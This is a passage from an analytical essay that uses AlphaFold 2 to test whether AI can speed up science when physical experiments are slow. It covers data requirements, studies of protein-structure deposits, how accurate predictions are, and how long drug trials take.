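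In one study Anissimov cites, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they must have seen Napoleon's portrait before, along with thousands of other faces, so the example shows how little new information a well-prepared mind needs. Similarly, after training on a huge archive, AlphaFold 2 can usually predict a new protein's structure from its sequence and those of some related proteins.

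His historical examples are better. People in the ancient world had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. Sometimes everything an invention needs is available and nobody combines it. AlphaFold 2 fits this pattern quite well, because the other groups at CASP14 could use the same public archive and did much worse. A better method got more out of the same data, which should make us less confident that other fields have exhausted theirs.

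AlphaFold 2 had abundant data, so it did not test Anissimov's claim or show that a better mind could manage with hardly any data. Even the 10,000 structures that are nearly enough for this kind of network are far more than ten experiments would provide. A proper test would give a stronger and a weaker system the same small amount of evidence on a question new to both.

### Which problems resemble protein structure

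Nielsen's *How is AI impacting science?* (2023) calls AlphaFold 2 a "concrete prototype" for how AI may affect discovery. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* is more skeptical that science now needs only larger systems of the same sort. Whether AlphaFold 2 is a good prototype depends largely on what data a problem requires and whether anyone has them.

Mathematics requires no new data. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve a certain logic problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Neither finding the answer nor checking it required a physical experiment. This is strong evidence of what AI can do by thinking, but it does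 not count against Kelly's argument, which was about problems that need experiments.

The data needed to predict protein structures already existed, and the difficulty was using them. Kelly's argument is most vulnerable here, because from the outside it can be hard to tell a problem like this from one whose data are missing. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody had measured the full structures of most human proteins, so in that sense the data on those proteins were missing. But measurements of other proteins, together with sequences from many species, could largely make up for the missing data.

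Kelly uses ageing as his example of a problem whose data are missing, and he may be right about it. Data are certainly scarce in some parts of biology. The Long Now Foundation cites MedPix, a leading database of medical images, which has only 59,000 images, and a large public collection of 3D images of human stem cells, which has about 32,000. The foundation estimates that AI needs about a thousand times as many.

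That multiple can't be a general rule. The protein archive was only about three times the size of MedPix, and a small part of it would have been nearly enough. How much data a method needs depends on how much structure the problem has and how much of that structure the designers can build into the method. Evolution's traces in the sequences helped AlphaFold 2, and perhaps ageing has its own indirect evidence, such as the genomes of species with very different lifespans. But no archive can contain the long-term effects of a treatment nobody has taken, so people would still have to wait for a clinical trial to reveal them.

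AI could also help to collect the missing data. Semafor published a forecast in July 2026 that future discoveries in biology will come from applying pattern recognition to new measurements at a huge scale, with robots keeping laboratories running around the clock. If the forecast is right, Kelly will have been right that thinking was only part of the work, but AI will still speed up biology a great deal, which weakens his suggestion that readers can relax.

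An atypical problem can also be important. Kohli (2026) describes using AI on "root node" bottlenecks, which are problems whose solutions make it possible to tackle many others, and counts protein folding among them. A few successes of this kind could transform a field even if most of its problems still needed experiments. This is a reason to care about AlphaFold 2, but each of the problems it makes approachable may still need its own data.

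### Whether AI research needs slow experiments

The most important problem for an intelligence explosion is how to build a better AI. Kelly's claim about time is weaker here, since most of the experiments run on computers. But the experiments need chips and electricity, and chip factories and power stations take a long time to build.

Thorstad argues that one slow step of this kind can hold back the whole process. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, the work as a whole speeds up by:

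1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

When *f* is nine-tenths, the total speed-up can never exceed tenfold, however large *s* becomes. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. Researchers could also switch to other work, such as looking for methods that need fewer chips. The limit counts heavily against an explosion that takes a day, but much less against one that takes a few years.

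Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on many tasks. One of his examples, taken from a survey published in 2022, is protein folding. This is an odd choice, because AlphaFold 2's leap at CASP14 seems to have come at least as much from a better design as from more computing power. Progress can be slow for years while people add computing power, then jump when somebody has a better idea.

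But people came up with that idea. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot design a better network. It learned from some of its own predictions, but its engineers planned and ran that procedure. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can improve AI without long waits for hardware. Better evidence would come from measuring how much time AI systems that do AI research spend thinking and how much they spend waiting for chips.

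## What happened to experiments and drug development afterwards

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and predicted structures for about 365,000 proteins. A year later its public database held more than 200 million. Structural biologists kept measuring structures in the laboratory, which they would have had little reason to do if predictions were as good as measurements. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted the structures that laboratories deposited in the PDB from 2017 to early 2024 and found no slowdown after the release. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after July 2021, so the laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

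Some of this may be habit. Hill and Stein note that expert scientists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, even after it stops being useful. But journals, including *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*, published new structures about as often as before, so other scientists presumably still wanted them.

Many biologists used AlphaFold 2 to make their experiments easier. As at CASP14, its models could supply the phases missing from X-ray data. Before 2021, biologists who got phases from a model nearly always started from the solved structure of a similar protein. By early 2024, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time when no similar structure had been solved, but only about 10% of the time when one had. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that predictions have worked even where every model from the PDB had failed.

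### Which experiments became more common

AlphaFold 2 predicted some proteins much better than others. If its predictions changed what laboratories did, work on well-predicted proteins should have grown at a different rate from work on badly predicted ones after the release. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, tested this on 530,495 proteins. They measured each protein's coverage, which is the share of its amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. Then they fitted this equation to the deposits for each protein *p* in each year *t* from 2017 to 2025:

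log(expected deposits) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Postₜ × Coverageₚ + controls

The term αₚ is each protein's usual level of activity, and λₜ accounts for anything that affects all proteins in a given year. Postₜ is 1 after 2021 and 0 before. The coefficient β measures how much more the work grew on a fully covered protein than on one with no coverage, and exp(β) − 1 expresses this difference as a percentage.

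| Kind of deposit | Estimated effect of full coverage |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Follow-up structures of proteins already solved | +64% |
| New shapes of a known protein | +41% |
| Structures with a biologically relevant small molecule | +22% |
| First structure in a family of similar sequences | −49% |
| Folds not seen before | −62% |

The 41% compares proteins with one another, so it does not mean that laboratories deposited 41% more structures because of AlphaFold 2, and it is compatible with the nearly flat total that Hill and Stein found. It also compares two extremes, and few proteins have coverage near zero. The difference between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins was 14% for all deposits and 21% for follow-ups.

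The number of protein structures solved for the first time did not increase after AlphaFold 2's release. Mohnen and Gans estimated that it fell by 31%, but they also found a fall when they reran the analysis as if the release had happened in 2016. Part of the decline therefore started before AlphaFold 2, probably because biologists had already solved the easier proteins.

Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern by two opposing effects. Predicting a protein's overall shape reduces the value of experiments that would mainly have revealed that shape. It also makes other experiments easier, because a biologist who wants to see how a protein changes when a drug binds to it no longer has to work out the basic shape first. The first effect is strongest for proteins nobody has solved, and the second for proteins that researchers already know. On this account, AlphaFold 2 replaced some experiments but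 increased demand for experiments on what it could not predict. The drop in new folds could matter later, because future predictors will be trained on the structures that laboratories determine.

The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned coverage at random. AlphaFold 2 does best on proteins with many known relatives, which might have attracted more follow-up work anyway. Mohnen and Gans control for seven characteristics, such as the size of a protein's family and how often laboratories had already solved the protein's structure, and they find little sign of diverging trends before the release. But to read β as the effect of AlphaFold 2, they must also assume that proteins would have followed parallel trends at levels of coverage they never had, which no data can check.

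Mohnen and Gans's finding of fewer first structures among well-predicted proteins is also in dispute. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, find that the share of structural work devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend, and the change was concentrated in well-predicted proteins.

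The two studies' different definitions of novelty probably don't explain all of the conflict between them. Sun and colleagues follow the whole field over time, so anything else that changed around 2021 could affect their result, although they find no similar break among papers that don't cite AlphaFold. Hill and Stein lean towards the more optimistic view. They find that papers on the function, disease role and other properties of proteins with previously unsolved structures rose by 16–25% relative to papers on proteins with solved ones. These papers exclude structure determination, so biologists could be studying more unfamiliar proteins without solving more of their structures. The evidence that follow-up work grew is therefore stronger than the evidence of a shift away from new folds.

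### How predictions compare with measurements

Kelly argued that researchers must test computer models against the physical world, at the speed the physical world allows. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaFold this way, by comparing its predictions with 102 density maps from X-ray experiments. A density map shows where the electrons in a crystal are, and biologists fit a model of the protein to it. Terwilliger's team had made the maps with help from AlphaFold and without looking at the structures in the Protein Data Bank, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

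The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the structures in the PDB. Some predictions were slightly bent or had whole sections in the wrong place. Correcting for this raised the predictions' average correlation to only 0.67.

Proteins are flexible, so two experiments on the same protein differ a little when it crystallises in different ways. The typical difference between two such experiments was 0.6 ångströms, compared with 1.0 between a prediction and an experiment. About 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence (above 90) were more than 2 ångströms off, while 5% differed by that much between two experiments. The predictions also put 20% of side chains in a different position from the experimental structure, and at least 7% of side chains clearly contradicted the data.

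An error of 1 ångström makes little difference to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket. If 15 side chains line the pocket and each has a 7% chance of being clearly wrong, all 15 are free of clear errors only about a third of the time (0.93¹⁵ ≈ 0.34). This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. Henderson, in *AlphaFold in drug discovery*, says that a prediction's reliability for a chemistry decision depends heavily on the target and the question.

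This supports Kelly for fine detail, but it doesn't mean researchers must measure every protein before using its prediction. The 102 maps provided error rates for each level of AlphaFold's confidence. Errors exceeded 2 ångströms for 10% of amino acids in the top confidence band and 77% of those scoring below 70. Researchers can use these rates for other proteins, with some caution because the sample came from relatively difficult structures. The rates don't identify which confident predictions are wrong, so a project that depends on one pocket still needs an experiment.

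### From a structure to a medicine

Hill and Stein describe the development of saquinavir, an HIV drug. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers found that HIV could not produce infectious particles when mutations disabled its protease enzyme. Structural biologists published the enzyme's structure in 1989, and chemists used the shape of its binding site to design molecules that would block it. Researchers then test promising molecules of this kind in animals to see how the body absorbs and breaks them down and whether they are toxic. Those that pass go into human trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved saquinavir in 1995.

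A program like AlphaFold 2 could have supplied a structure before 1989, but it would not have removed the six years between the structure and the approval. Six years was already fast, since the process usually takes 10 to 15 years. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to regulators, who created faster reviews because of the epidemic.

Computation can do more to shorten the design work. A chemist with a structure can screen molecules on a computer and make only the promising ones. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. But a molecule can fit a protein's pocket and still bind too weakly to work. Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design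 as first trials approach* (2026) describes this as a better way to choose candidates for expensive laboratory tests. In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that IsoDDE predicts more accurately than AlphaFold 3.

Before researchers can use better predictions of binding, they have to choose which protein to target. Hill and Stein looked for an increase in published tests of drug-like molecules on proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 had newly predicted. They found none by 2024, though their estimates are noisy and companies keep many such tests private. A shortage of possible targets probably doesn't explain this, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein suggest that researchers first have to learn what the proteins with newly predicted structures do in disease,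 which takes experiments on cells and animals.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Isomorphic Labs has not yet tested a drug in people. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was preparing for its first human trials. Sixteen months later, when it raised $5 billion, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results "setting the stage for clinical entry". The delay is short compared with the usual length of drug development, and it is little evidence of whether the drugs will work.

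Other companies are further along, but no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. One company dropped an earlier AI candidate in Phase 1, and another candidate failed in Phase 2.

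The three phases of clinical trials take up much of the time left once there is a drug candidate. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months, and about 70% of drugs pass. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works and takes up to two years, and about 33% pass. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and 25–30% pass. Multiplying these rates gives a new drug about a 6–7% chance of passing all three phases.

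Computation could raise the Phase 2 pass rate a lot. If better molecules raised it from 33% to 66%, twice as many drugs would get through that phase, but each successful drug would still spend as long in trials as before.

### Four ways to speed up a trial

In *Think Twice*, Anissimov argues that an AI could speed up experiments by running them faster, more efficiently or in parallel, and by choosing better ones. For speed, he suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. For efficiency, he imagines sensors good enough to get from ten cells the information that now takes a million. His example of parallel work is an existing robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

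All four methods could help a chemist looking for a molecule that binds to a protein. They help less in testing whether a cancer drug keeps patients alive for five years. Parallel trials can test many drugs in the same five years, provided enough patients volunteer. More efficient trials need fewer patients, so they finish recruiting sooner. Better choices of what to test reduce the number of failed rounds, which could save the most time. But with any of these three methods, each trial still takes at least five years. Only a faster experiment could shorten that, and researchers can't learn how long a patient will live from a chemical network that imitates a cell.

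Kelly's claim about time therefore holds for the length of a single trial of this kind, but not for the number of trials.

### Amodei and Teslo on proving that a drug works

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to increase the number and quality of new drugs so much that regulators will be unprepared. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that he predicts many "interventions that work really well out of the blue" and wants a faster route to approval for strong candidates. His forecast depends on how good AI becomes, and he concedes that AI companies haven't yet delivered on their big promises.

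Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replies that improving the odds that a drug works doesn't make it faster to prove that it works. If a trial measures whether patients stay in remission for five years, researchers have to wait five years for the result.

Teslo is right about the odds, but Amodei is also talking about drugs with much larger effects, which can take less time to prove effective. Suppose half the patients with some cancer survive five years, and the risk of death is the same each year. About 13% of patients then die in the first year. A drug that raises five-year survival to 60% lowers first-year deaths to about 10%. A trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference after one year, at the usual 5% significance level. If the drug raises five-year survival to 90%, first-year deaths fall to about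 2%, and roughly 90 patients in each group are enough.

Doctors could learn within about a year of treatment that an extremely good drug saves lives, but not whether the cancer returns in the fourth year or whether the drug does harm later on. Regulators would have to decide how much of that uncertainty to accept. Amodei and Teslo also disagree about policy. He wants less demanding trials, while she wants more and faster early-stage trials in people.

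Both want better endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures. If a biomarker, such as the level of some molecule in the blood, reliably predicted survival, a trial could measure that instead of waiting to see how long patients live. AI might help find one, but Transformer points out that the data would have to come from human trials running at their present pace. Old trials could supply some of the data. But a biomarker that predicts survival with existing drugs may not do so with a drug that works differently. The first drug of a new kind would therefore probably still need the long trial, though later ones like it might not.
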